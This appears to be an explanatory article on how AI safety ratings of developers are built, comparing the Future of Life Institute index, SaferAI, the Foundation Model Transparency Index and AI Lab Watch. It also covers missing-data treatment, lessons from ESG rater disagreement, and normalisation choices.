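# Designing AI Safety Ratings of Developers That Resist Gaming and Scaling Artefacts

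## How AI developers are rated for safety

An AI safety rating is a published score, grade or rank that compares AI developers by how well they manage the risks of the AI they build. Developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek that build and release general-purpose AI models. The raters are nonprofits, a university-led team and one individual with a website. They have no legal power over the developers and work mostly from what the developers publish, plus whatever the developers choose to disclose when asked.

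Developer safety ratings sometimes include results from testing models, but most of their evidence concerns the company, such as whether it lets outside experts test a model before release, who inside can stop a launch, and what happens to an employee who reports a danger. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares models rather than developers, based on how the models behave when they act as autonomous agents. It shows open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) doing worst.

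### From evidence to a grade

Every rating described below is a composite rating, a single score, grade or rank that the rater computes from many indicators. An indicator is one measured item, such as whether outside experts test a model before release. Raters usually group indicators into domains, such as governance or risk assessment, and score each domain as a whole. The rubric is the set of written rules that determine what score the evidence earns.

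The standard manual for building such ratings, in any field, is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its full procedure also covers matters such as missing data and tests of robustness. The core of it, with the final grade that many AI ratings add, comes down to six steps:

1. Select: the rater chooses which developers to cover and which indicators to collect evidence on.
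2. Score: one or more people read the evidence on each developer and turn it into marks under the rubric.
3. Normalise: the rater converts the marks to a common scale, so that a yes-or-no item and a test result can go into the same sum.
4. Weight: the rater decides how much each indicator and each domain should count.
5. Combine: the rater adds or averages the weighted marks into one number per developer.
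6. Grade: the rater turns that number into a letter, a rank or a pass mark for publication.

Each step requires a choice, and competent people choose differently. The four ratings below differ most in how much they leave to the scorer's judgement.

### Four ratings and how each reaches its number

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The Index rates nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Existential safety here means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that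 could match or exceed human abilities.

The Institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 and sent each developer a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. They organized all of this into grading sheets for seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise and gave each developer one letter grade per domain. The experts received no instructions on how much each indicator should count, so one could base a governance grade mainly on whistleblower protection and another on the company's legal structure.

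Each letter grade stands for a number on the scale American universities use for grade averages, from 4.3 for an A+ through 4.0 for an A and 3.7 for an A- down to 0 for an F. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

| Developer | Score | Grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
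|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
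| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Overall scores are rounded down to letter grades, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Outsiders can only roughly check the final step, which averages the domain scores. Google DeepMind's six domain letters convert to 2.3, 2.0, 2.0, 1.0, 1.7 and 2.7, which average 1.95, but its published score is 2.01. The gap presumably comes from rounding the domain scores to letters. The earlier steps are harder to retrace because the Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and uses no fixed weights.

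SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, gives its scorers less discretion and considers far less evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one, as they had pledged to do at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. It excludes research papers and the reports that developers issue with each model. Its 65 weighted indicators, which the paper terms criteria, adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk that the company will accept in each area, which for biological weapons might be a number of deaths.

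The rubric defines seven marks for each criterion, from 0 to 100%. A framework earns 25% for partially addressing the criterion with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% for substantial detail with only minor gaps. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The researchers weighted the criteria by their own view of what matters for managing risk, and gave equal weight to four domains: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Anthropic scores 26, 21, 41 and 49% in these domains, for an average of 34%, the highest overall result. OpenAI follows at 33%, the median is 18%, and Cohere is last at 8%.

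These scores are low, but the study describes its standard as deliberately aspirational. To show what is within reach, it also calculates a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of an imaginary developer that matched the best mark any of the twelve achieved on each criterion. This is good evidence that at least one developer has managed each provision, but weaker evidence that one company could adopt them all at once.

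Two researchers did the first scoring, two more reviewed it, and the study gives the reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 marks, so a reader who thinks SaferAI has been unfair to a company can find the exact mark to dispute. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The Institute takes the indicators and some of the evidence for its own safety-frameworks domain from SaferAI, though the Institute's panel does the scoring. Agreement between the two about frameworks therefore counts for less than agreement between independent raters.

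The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University in 2023, goes furthest in replacing judgement with counting. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company gets one point for each item it disclosed adequately, and its score is the total. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on which practices would satisfy it, and an example of an adequate disclosure. The index has no explicit weights, but the number of indicators in each domain determines how much that domain counts towards the score.

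Seven companies wrote their own reports for the purpose, and the team compiled reports on the other six, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two team members then independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. All 13 companies then saw their provisional scores and could reply, after which scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. IBM finished with 95, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. The average was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier.

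Companies earn those points for openness. On some questions, a company can earn a point by explaining that it does not hold the information and naming the supplier that does. Still, several of the questions cover the same topics as a safety rating, including outside evaluation of risks, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and whistleblower protection. All the ratings described here also depend heavily on what developers disclose.

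AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman ran alone, is no longer active and was last updated in September 2025. In its July 2025 version, AI Lab Watch (2025) rated seven developers in seven categories and published each category's weight, from 27% for risk assessment to 6% for planning, so anyone could recalculate the totals. Anthropic scored 44% on risk assessment, which added 11.9 points after weighting, and 68% on supporting safety research, which added 9.5. The other five categories added about 6 points, for a total of 27%. Google DeepMind scored 21% overall, OpenAI 17%, and the other four developers 5% or less.

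The scorecard's website carried the warning that "the scores on particular criteria and the weights are largely judgment calls". When launching the scorecard, Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and preferred to see the project as a collection of information. One reader asked why the site then displayed so many of them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and carried real information that a more cautious format would lose. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help people navigate what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean.

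Every rater should explain what its scores mean. A score of 37 in the Transparency Index is clear because it counts items disclosed. SaferAI's 34% is harder to interpret because it is a weighted average of marks against a standard that no developer comes close to meeting, though its rubric defines each mark in words. OpenAI's 2.28 from the Future of Life Institute is an average of opinions from experts who may each have had different things in mind.

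### Who uses the ratings

Journalists are the most visible users of these ratings. The Future of Life Institute lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, Reuters and many others among the outlets that covered earlier editions of its AI Safety Index. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported an earlier round of SaferAI's scores. Axios's article on the 2026 Index, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, led with the weakened promises and then gave the ranks and grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the panel's concern about military contracts is the panel's own assessment and doesn't prove that military use by itself makes a model unsafe.

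Stelling and colleagues expect ratings of safety frameworks to help regulators check the frameworks against the law, investors judge their exposure to AI risks, and businesses that build on a model see what liabilities they might inherit. Their study also cites research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. The legal use has become more pressing because California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Regulators therefore have reason to care which promises are firm enough to enforce.

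Much of this describes how the ratings are meant to be used. There is less evidence of how they are actually used, and a good part of it comes from the raters. Wan and colleagues report that the first Transparency Index influenced the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. They also report that in 2024 companies set up internal processes to respond to the Index, and that each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The disclosures are stronger evidence than the claim about influence, because anyone can read them.

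Developers use the ratings too, and the raters encourage it. The Future of Life Institute's website lists changes that would raise each company's score "with relatively modest effort". Max Tegmark, the Institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting internal discussions at the companies, and took responses from more than half of them as a sign that they care. Tegmark has an obvious interest in thinking so, and filling in a questionnaire is weak evidence of changed practice. Mistral, which came last and did not answer the survey, told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers decide which safety controls to build in.

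### Two ways a rating goes wrong

All these users take a higher score to mean better safety practice, but sometimes the difference comes from the arithmetic alone. In the 2026 Index, Z.ai ranks fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87, although Alibaba Cloud has the same letter grade as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in the sixth. The order depends on fractions too small to show in the letter grades. An investor or a job applicant can learn nothing about either company from a difference of 0.01 on a scale that runs to 4.3, yet it determines which company is placed higher in headlines. Choices about scales, weights and averages can move developers much further than that.

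The other failure is gaming. Once a score matters, a developer can raise it without improving what it is meant to measure. For example, one of the ten information-sharing indicators in the Future of Life Institute's Index is whether the developer completed the Institute's own survey. Completing it gives the reviewers better evidence but does not make any model safer. Written promises give developers more room for gaming. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Their study scores frameworks at face value, so a promise like this raises a developer's score whether or not the developer keeps it.

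## What a safety rating measures, and why raters disagree

xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. A rater could score xAI on what it promised, what it disclosed, whether it tested the model properly, or what happened once people began to use it. A company may do well on one of these and badly on another, so a safety score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which ones the rater scored.

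### Commitments, disclosures, practices and outcomes

A commitment is a developer's statement of what it will do, such as a promise in its safety framework to bring in outside auditors. A disclosure is information the developer has released, such as a model card with test results. An implemented practice is something the developer does, such as giving outside experts access to a model before release. An outcome is what happens in the world as a result, such as whether criminals use the model to break into computer networks.

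The Future of Life Institute rates all four. Its safety-frameworks domain covers published policies, which are mostly commitments, and its information-sharing domain covers openness. Its risk-assessment domain focuses on "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", and its current-harms domain on "demonstrated safety outcomes". Some domains mix kinds of evidence. Information sharing includes whether a company signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is a commitment, and current harms includes whether it watermarks its output, which is a practice. An overall grade of C from the Institute averages all these kinds of evidence.

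xAI's promise still counted on paper after the company broke it. The paper was changing too. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that call for extra precautions, and the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which had come out in July, exceeds the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

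A developer can report its safety practices well even when those practices are poor. One that tests a model for two days and publishes an accurate, detailed account of the testing deserves high marks for disclosure and low marks for testing. A company's written policy can also be better than its conduct. The Future of Life Institute reports reasonable scores for the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy, but considers that the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

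A careful developer might run every test an expert would ask for and still miss an ability that criminals later exploit. A careless developer that gets lucky is a bigger problem for raters. Catastrophes are rare, so a company that never tested whether its models could help with biological weapons would probably have the same clean record as one that tested thoroughly.

Outcomes are better evidence about common harms, but even these are hard to count. The Future of Life Institute relies heavily on benchmarks, standardised tests of how a model behaves, and acknowledges that they probably understate the harm. They miss the effects of AI on schools, for example, and deaths that families blame on chatbots. Alibaba Cloud gets an F for risk assessment, and reviewers found little sign that it looks for severe dangers. It gets a C- for current harms, and the Institute says its models did better on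 benchmarks than expected.

SaferAI scores companies only on their commitments, whether or not they keep them. Stelling and colleagues warn that the scores may underrate a company that manages risk well but writes little about it. The scores also depend on whether a framework contains a provision, regardless of how good the provision is. A company can earn marks for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit and then hiring auditors who lack expertise or independence.

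They respond that companies ought to document these practices publicly, so a low score is a fair criticism of the framework even if staff do better in private. That is a good answer for a regulator who has to enforce the framework, but less helpful to someone deciding whether to work at the company, who wants to know what happens inside.

Raters can draw on evidence beyond a company's current framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that an old research paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. If the current framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic still does it.

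### Treating missing evidence

A rater who finds nothing on an indicator faces the same uncertainty, because the company may be doing nothing or doing a great deal without disclosing it. The Future of Life Institute deals with this partly by choosing indicators on which it can find evidence. It doesn't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, because companies rarely disclose this. AI Lab Watch included the topic and gave it 12% of the total score. Google DeepMind scored 5% on it, Anthropic 3% and the other five developers zero. These scores are based on public information, so they could reflect weak security or a sensible reluctance to describe it.

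Stelling and colleagues' rubric scores a criterion 0% if the framework never mentions it, which is one of several ways to treat missing information. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* sets out three for the AI Pluralism Index, which rates how far the people affected by AI can shape it. The same arithmetic would work for a safety rating. Each indicator gets a mark from 0 to 1. It gets a 0 if there is evidence that the company lacks the practice, and is treated as unknown if there is no evidence.

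Suppose a domain has *n* indicators, the rater has evidence on *k* of them, and the marks on those *k* add up to *T*. The measures are:

- Evidence score, with unknowns counted as 0: *T* / *n*
- Known-only score, with unknowns left out: *T* / *k*
- Optimistic score, with unknowns counted as 1: (*T* + *n* − *k*) / *n*
- Coverage, the share of indicators with any evidence: *k* / *n*

Mushkani then averages the scores of four equally weighted domains. Within a domain, the evidence score equals the known-only score multiplied by coverage, and the optimistic score exceeds the evidence score by 1 minus coverage. At 30% coverage, a company's score can therefore vary by 70% of the scale, depending on what is assumed about the unknowns.

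An example with two invented companies and ten indicators shows how this affects a ranking. The open company provides evidence on nine indicators and gets six full marks, one half mark and two zeros. The closed company provides evidence on three and gets two full marks and one half mark.

| | Open company | Closed company |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of marks | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Coverage | 90% | 30% |
| Unknowns counted as 0 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
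| Unknowns left out | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Unknowns counted as 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

When the rater leaves unknowns out, the closed company scores higher, based on three indicators that it may have chosen to disclose because it does well on them. Its real practices could be better or worse than the open company's. To match the open company, it would need to average between 0.57 and 0.71 on the seven indicators it keeps hidden, depending on the open company's one unknown.

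Leaving unknowns out also penalises disclosure. If the closed company published evidence worth half a mark on a fourth indicator, its known-only score would fall from 0.83 to 0.75. If the open company deleted the pages that earned its two zeros, its score would rise from 0.72 to 0.93. Counting unknowns as 0 removes both incentives to hide evidence, because the closed company would gain 0.05 by publishing and the open company would gain nothing by deleting. But companies would still have no reason to admit failures, since an admitted failure and missing evidence would both score 0.

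Scoring undisclosed information as zero is harsh but often sensible. Publishing a whistleblowing policy takes little effort, and few companies with a good policy would have a reason to hide it. A zero is much less justified for security, because a detailed description could help an attacker.

For buyers and safety-critical uses, Mushkani recommends the evidence score, with minimum levels for the total, each domain and coverage. For research, Mushkani recommends reporting the known-only score with the whole range from the evidence score to the optimistic one. The paper calls the known-only score the midpoint of that range, which is misleading because it falls in the middle only when it equals 0.5. The closed company's range runs from 0.25 to 0.95, so the middle is 0.60, well below its known-only score of 0.83. Anyone who takes the known-only score as a best guess will overrate companies that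 disclose only favourable information.

The most useful finding of the index's pilot may be its low coverage, which ran from roughly 15% to 40%, with a median near 18%. OpenAI had the highest known-only score, 0.32, and the highest coverage, about 40%. Anthropic followed with 0.20 and about 28%. If coverage were the same in every domain, OpenAI's full range would be about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's about 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges overlap, so the pilot doesn't show which company gives the public more influence, and Mushkani presents the early results as a baseline rather than a definitive ranking.

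Ratings based on expert opinion have no formula for missing information. The Future of Life Institute, for example, gives its reviewers the evidence it has and lets them decide what any gaps mean. The five developers that answered its survey hold the top five places. xAI took part in the previous edition but didn't answer this time, and it fell from fourth to seventh.

Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer the survey, and good answers may fill gaps that reviewers would otherwise mark down. Answering also earns credit under the survey indicator. We can't separate these explanations using the rankings alone, and xAI may have fallen for other reasons. But Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud did not, so credit for answering could by itself explain the 0.01 difference between them.

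### Do larger companies score better because they publish more?

Evidence on this comes from the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies that agencies sell to investors, which cover matters such as pollution, treatment of workers and board independence. In *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score*, Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2019) analysed Thomson Reuters' ASSET4 ratings. They found that scores tended to be higher for companies that were larger, had more resources for supplying data, or had more data available about them. They questioned whether the scoring method favoured large firms while failing to give investors what they needed.

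Refinitiv, whose database succeeded ASSET4, claimed to have minimised the size bias, but Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel (2023) repeated the analysis in *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* and found that it remained. The effect is less uniform than these two studies suggest. In *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency*, Gregory (2024) found that larger firms scored higher with every agency, but by varying amounts. When Gregory also accounted for industry, many combinations of agency and sector showed no significant link. Some of the apparent advantage of size may come from the industries in which large firms operate, although splitting the data into smaller groups also makes a real effect harder to detect.

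A link between company size and score doesn't prove that a rating is biased, because large firms can afford specialist staff and may manage their risks better. Raters may also reward disclosure deliberately, because investors can't inspect every factory and want companies to publish more. A rating meant to measure transparency should give higher scores to companies that disclose more.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers on what they disclose. Its 2025 summary, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), reports that the five open-weight developers as a group outscored the eight closed ones in every domain. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta still finished in the bottom half, since letting people download a model does not tell them how the company built it. OpenAI and Google earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture,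 yet they come second and third in the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking. A rating that rewards disclosure is biased when the rater presents it as a measure of safe practice.

SaferAI has tried to reduce the advantage of size. Its first round of ratings drew on all public documents, including research papers. Stelling and colleagues restricted the evidence to frameworks, partly because companies publish very different amounts, which could favour the larger ones. This restriction excluded most of the evidence about what companies had actually done.

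### What drives disagreement between raters

ESG ratings also provide the best evidence on why raters disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six agencies (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) gave the same 924 firms in 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. A firm in Sustainalytics's top tenth could score below average with another agency.

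The researchers traced the disagreement to three sources. Scope divergence arises when one agency covers a topic, such as lobbying, that another ignores. Measurement divergence arises when two agencies assess the same topic differently, for example when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and the other by court cases. Weight divergence arises when agencies attach different importance to a topic.

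To separate the three, Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 of the agencies' indicators into 64 shared categories and averaged each agency's marks within each category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's published scores. These simple weighted sums explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the scores, so the estimated weights were a good stand-in for the real ones. For any firm, the difference between two agencies' ratings then splits into three parts:

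*R*₁ − *R*₂ = (*w*₁*E*₁ − *w*₂*E*₂) + *w*\*(*C*₁ − *C*₂) + [(*w*₁ − *w*\*)*C*₁ − (*w*₂ − *w*\*)*C*₂]

Here *E* stands for an agency's marks in the categories only it covers, *C* for its marks in the categories both cover, and *w* for its weights, with each product summed over categories. The first part is scope. The second, measurement, uses the same weights, *w*\*, for both agencies, so only their marks can differ. The third, weight, is the remainder.

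Averaged over all 15 pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. These shares varied considerably between pairs. Scope explained 81% of the divergence between KLD and MSCI, which belong to the same company and probably share much of their data, while measurement explained 79% of the divergence between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv. Under an alternative statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, and weight remained minor. Although weights explain little of the disagreement between agencies, they can still matter a lot to the ranking within a single rating.

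The 56% includes differences between reasonable choices of evidence, so it is not an error rate. Staff turnover and court cases, for example, are both reasonable evidence about labour practices. The figure also depends on how finely Berg and colleagues divided the topics. Supply chains form a single category, so if one agency looks at child labour in them and another at emissions, the difference counts as measurement although it is closer to scope. With a coarser set of 26 categories, measurement's share rose to 60%. Berg and colleagues also set a firm's category score to zero wherever an agency had no data on it, so some of the measurement share may come from gaps in the evidence.

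Some of the disagreement is plainly error, though. Whether the same person chairs the board and runs the company is a matter of public record, yet the agencies' marks on it correlated at only 0.59. Their marks on membership of the UN Global Compact, a public pledge on responsible business, correlated at 0.92. On lobbying, firms that did well with Sustainalytics tended to do badly with Moody's ESG.

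Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a rater's overall view of a firm influences its marks on separate topics. The firm and category being rated explained 47% of the variation in category scores. Adding a term for each agency's overall view of each firm raised that to 62%. One possible cause is that agencies assign analysts to firms rather than to topics, so an analyst who admires a firm marks it generously on every topic. Questionnaires could produce the same pattern without any favouritism, because a firm that ignores them loses marks on every topic they cover.

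The halo effect can also bias AI safety ratings. An expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel may grade the same company in several domains, and Anthropic leads in five of the six. Anthropic may well deserve that, but outsiders can't test for a halo effect because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. SaferAI's procedure offers more protection because, after the first scoring, Stelling and colleagues had two more researchers check every mark for consistency across companies. This makes a general impression of one company less likely to skew its final scores.

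### Meta and Google DeepMind under two raters

Stelling and colleagues give Meta's framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%. They quote AI Lab Watch's scores as 5% for Meta and 20% for Google DeepMind, and AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scorecard gives 5% and 21%. The two raters almost agree about Google DeepMind but differ widely about Meta. AI Lab Watch's published weights show where the 16-point gap between the two companies on its July 2025 scorecard comes from.

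| AI Lab Watch category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information on risk | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
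| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |

The 3.9 points from safety research are due to a difference in scope. AI Lab Watch gives companies credit for publishing research on extreme risks and for helping outside researchers, while SaferAI does not count research papers in its ratings.

Risk assessment makes the largest contribution, 7.6 points, mainly because the two raters both cover it but measure it differently. AI Lab Watch scores whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and gives Meta 1%. Stelling and colleagues score what a company's framework commits it to, and give Meta 27% for risk analysis and evaluation against Google DeepMind's 21%. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios, such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network, and it earned the highest mark of any company for modelling risks. Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases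 such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta's plan for assessing risk can be clearer than Google DeepMind's even if Meta has shown much less testing.

Weights explain almost none of the gap. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven AI Lab Watch categories, so no choice of weights could put Meta ahead. Equal weights would give Google DeepMind about 20% and Meta about 4%, nearly the same as their published scores. Changing the weights of SaferAI's four domains could reverse the order of the two companies, but could not put Google DeepMind more than 7 points ahead.

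This is a rough version of the method in *Aggregate Confusion*, which needs many firms to produce reliable percentages. The result also depends on how the categories are matched. Someone who regards a written plan and a completed test as different subjects would attribute the 7.6 points to scope instead of measurement.

The Future of Life Institute's grades fit the same explanation. On safety frameworks, its panel gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, their smallest difference in any domain. On risk assessment, where the panel looks at what companies have done, the grades are C+ and D+. The agreement on frameworks is weak support, given the shared evidence, but the wider gap on practice would be expected if Meta's written policy is better than its conduct.

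### When disagreement is an error

If two raters disagree about a fact, such as whether a developer published a model card on the day it released a model, one of them has made a mistake or used older information, and checking the record will settle it. Disagreement over how to mark the same passage is harder to resolve. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could differ over whether a framework deserves 25% or 50% on a criterion. Clearer rubrics and second scorers reduce such differences.

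The raters disagree over Meta mostly because they measure different aspects of safety practice. Stelling and colleagues say their ratings complement the others for this reason, and the breakdown above largely supports them. But a journalist who sees Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind in one ranking and far behind in another may reasonably conclude that the raters are guessing. SaferAI could prevent some of that confusion by presenting its number as a score for written commitments wherever it appears.

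Credit agencies have an easier job because they all try to predict the same event, whether a borrower will default, and they work from mature accounting standards. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, 2025), a short summary of the earlier research, argues that ESG ratings will keep diverging because they have no single measurable outcome. Berg favours standardising what firms disclose, but warns that regulating how raters interpret it could hinder innovation. The same approach would suit AI safety ratings. If every developer reported its pre-release tests in the same format, raters would make fewer factual mistakes and fewer assumptions to fill gaps, while remaining free to disagree about what good testing looks like.

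Averaging several ratings works to the extent that raters make independent errors, which tend to cancel out. Berg and colleagues saw signs of this in ESG ratings, where agencies agreed more about a firm's overall environmental record than about its use of water or energy. But averaging can't reconcile ratings that measure different things. For example, the average of Meta's 21% and 5% is 13%, which measures neither its written commitments nor its record.

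## Normalisation: putting scores on one scale

Normalisation converts marks to a common scale. In the hospital ratings described below, changing the scale moved more hospitals to a different grade than changing the weights did.

The main choice is between relative and absolute scales. A relative scale is based on the group being rated, so a company's score depends partly on how the others did. An absolute scale is based on fixed standards, so the other companies don't affect the score.

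### Five common scales

In the formulas below, *x* is one company's raw mark on one indicator and *N* is the number of companies rated. For that indicator, min and max are the lowest and highest marks across all companies, μ is the average, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the marks spread around the average.

| Scale | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (*x* − min) / (max − min) | Position between the worst company (0) and the best (1) |
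| Z-score | (*x* − μ) / σ | Number of standard deviations above or below average |
| Percentile rank | (companies below + half of those level, itself included) / *N* | Position in the queue |
| Share of the best | *x* / max | Fraction of the leader's mark |
| Absolute | (*x* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*) | Position between a floor *L* and a target *U*, both fixed in advance |

The first four are relative. Where a lower number is better, as with waiting times, the rater flips the scale.

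Suppose five developers gave outside experts 10, 12, 14, 16 and 100 days to test a model. Suppose also that, on the absolute scale, the rater gives full marks for 20 days or more.

| Days | Min-max | Z-score | Percentile rank | Share of the best | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | −0.59 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.02 | −0.53 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 14 | 0.04 | −0.47 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
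| 16 | 0.07 | −0.41 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Min-max, z-scores and share of the best preserve the proportions between gaps, so one extreme company pushes the other four scores close together. Percentile ranks ignore the size of the gaps, so the outlier doesn't distort the other scores, but the step from 16 days to 100 counts the same as the step from 10 to 12. The absolute scale has a cap, which keeps the four ordinary companies apart but treats 100 days as no better than 20.

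Raters who want a relative scale can limit the effect of outliers before normalising. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites the Environmental Sustainability Index, which moved values in the top and bottom 2.5% to the cutoffs. The handbook also notes that a rater may want extreme values to count, if one exceptional result is worth more than many average ones.

Relative scales have the opposite problem when companies are nearly alike. If five companies' models refuse 97, 97.5, 98, 98.5 and 99% of harmful requests, min-max stretches that two-point range to fill the scale from 0 to 1. Z-scores run from −1.41 to 1.41 and percentile ranks from 0.1 to 0.9. Share of the best and an absolute scale from 0 to 100% keep the companies within about 0.02 of each other. Stretching is sometimes justified, since a model that refuses 97% lets through three times as many harmful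 requests as one that refuses 99%. But the formula also stretches trivial differences. If all five marks were identical, min-max and z-scores would require dividing zero by zero, and every company would get a percentile rank of 0.5, however good or bad the shared mark was.

Scoring each developer as a share of the best score works only if zero on the raw scale means none of the thing measured, as it does for days of testing. The OECD handbook illustrates the problem with other scales using an index that combines temperature and humidity. A country's score rises slightly from one year to the next if temperatures are in Celsius, but falls slightly if the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit.

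None of these formulas can correct raw marks whose spacing doesn't reflect differences in performance. Domínguez-Torreiro (2023), in *Step 4. Normalisation*, a training course from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that equal gaps between numbers on an ordered scale need not mean equal gaps in performance. SaferAI's seven marks are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. Stelling and colleagues put the finer steps at the ends because distinguishing nothing from almost nothing takes more precision than judging the middle. That is a sensible reason to include a 10% mark, but it doesn't show that moving from 25 to 50% improves safety two and a half times as much as moving from 0 to 10%.

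### SaferAI's table on different scales

SaferAI's scores for the twelve safety frameworks, shown here in percent, reflect one point in time. Anthropic's scores, for example, are for a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

| Developer | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.25 |
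| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.25 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24.25 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21.25 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20.50 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18.25 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 17.75 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16.00 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 15.50 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11.00 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10.00 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 7.75 |

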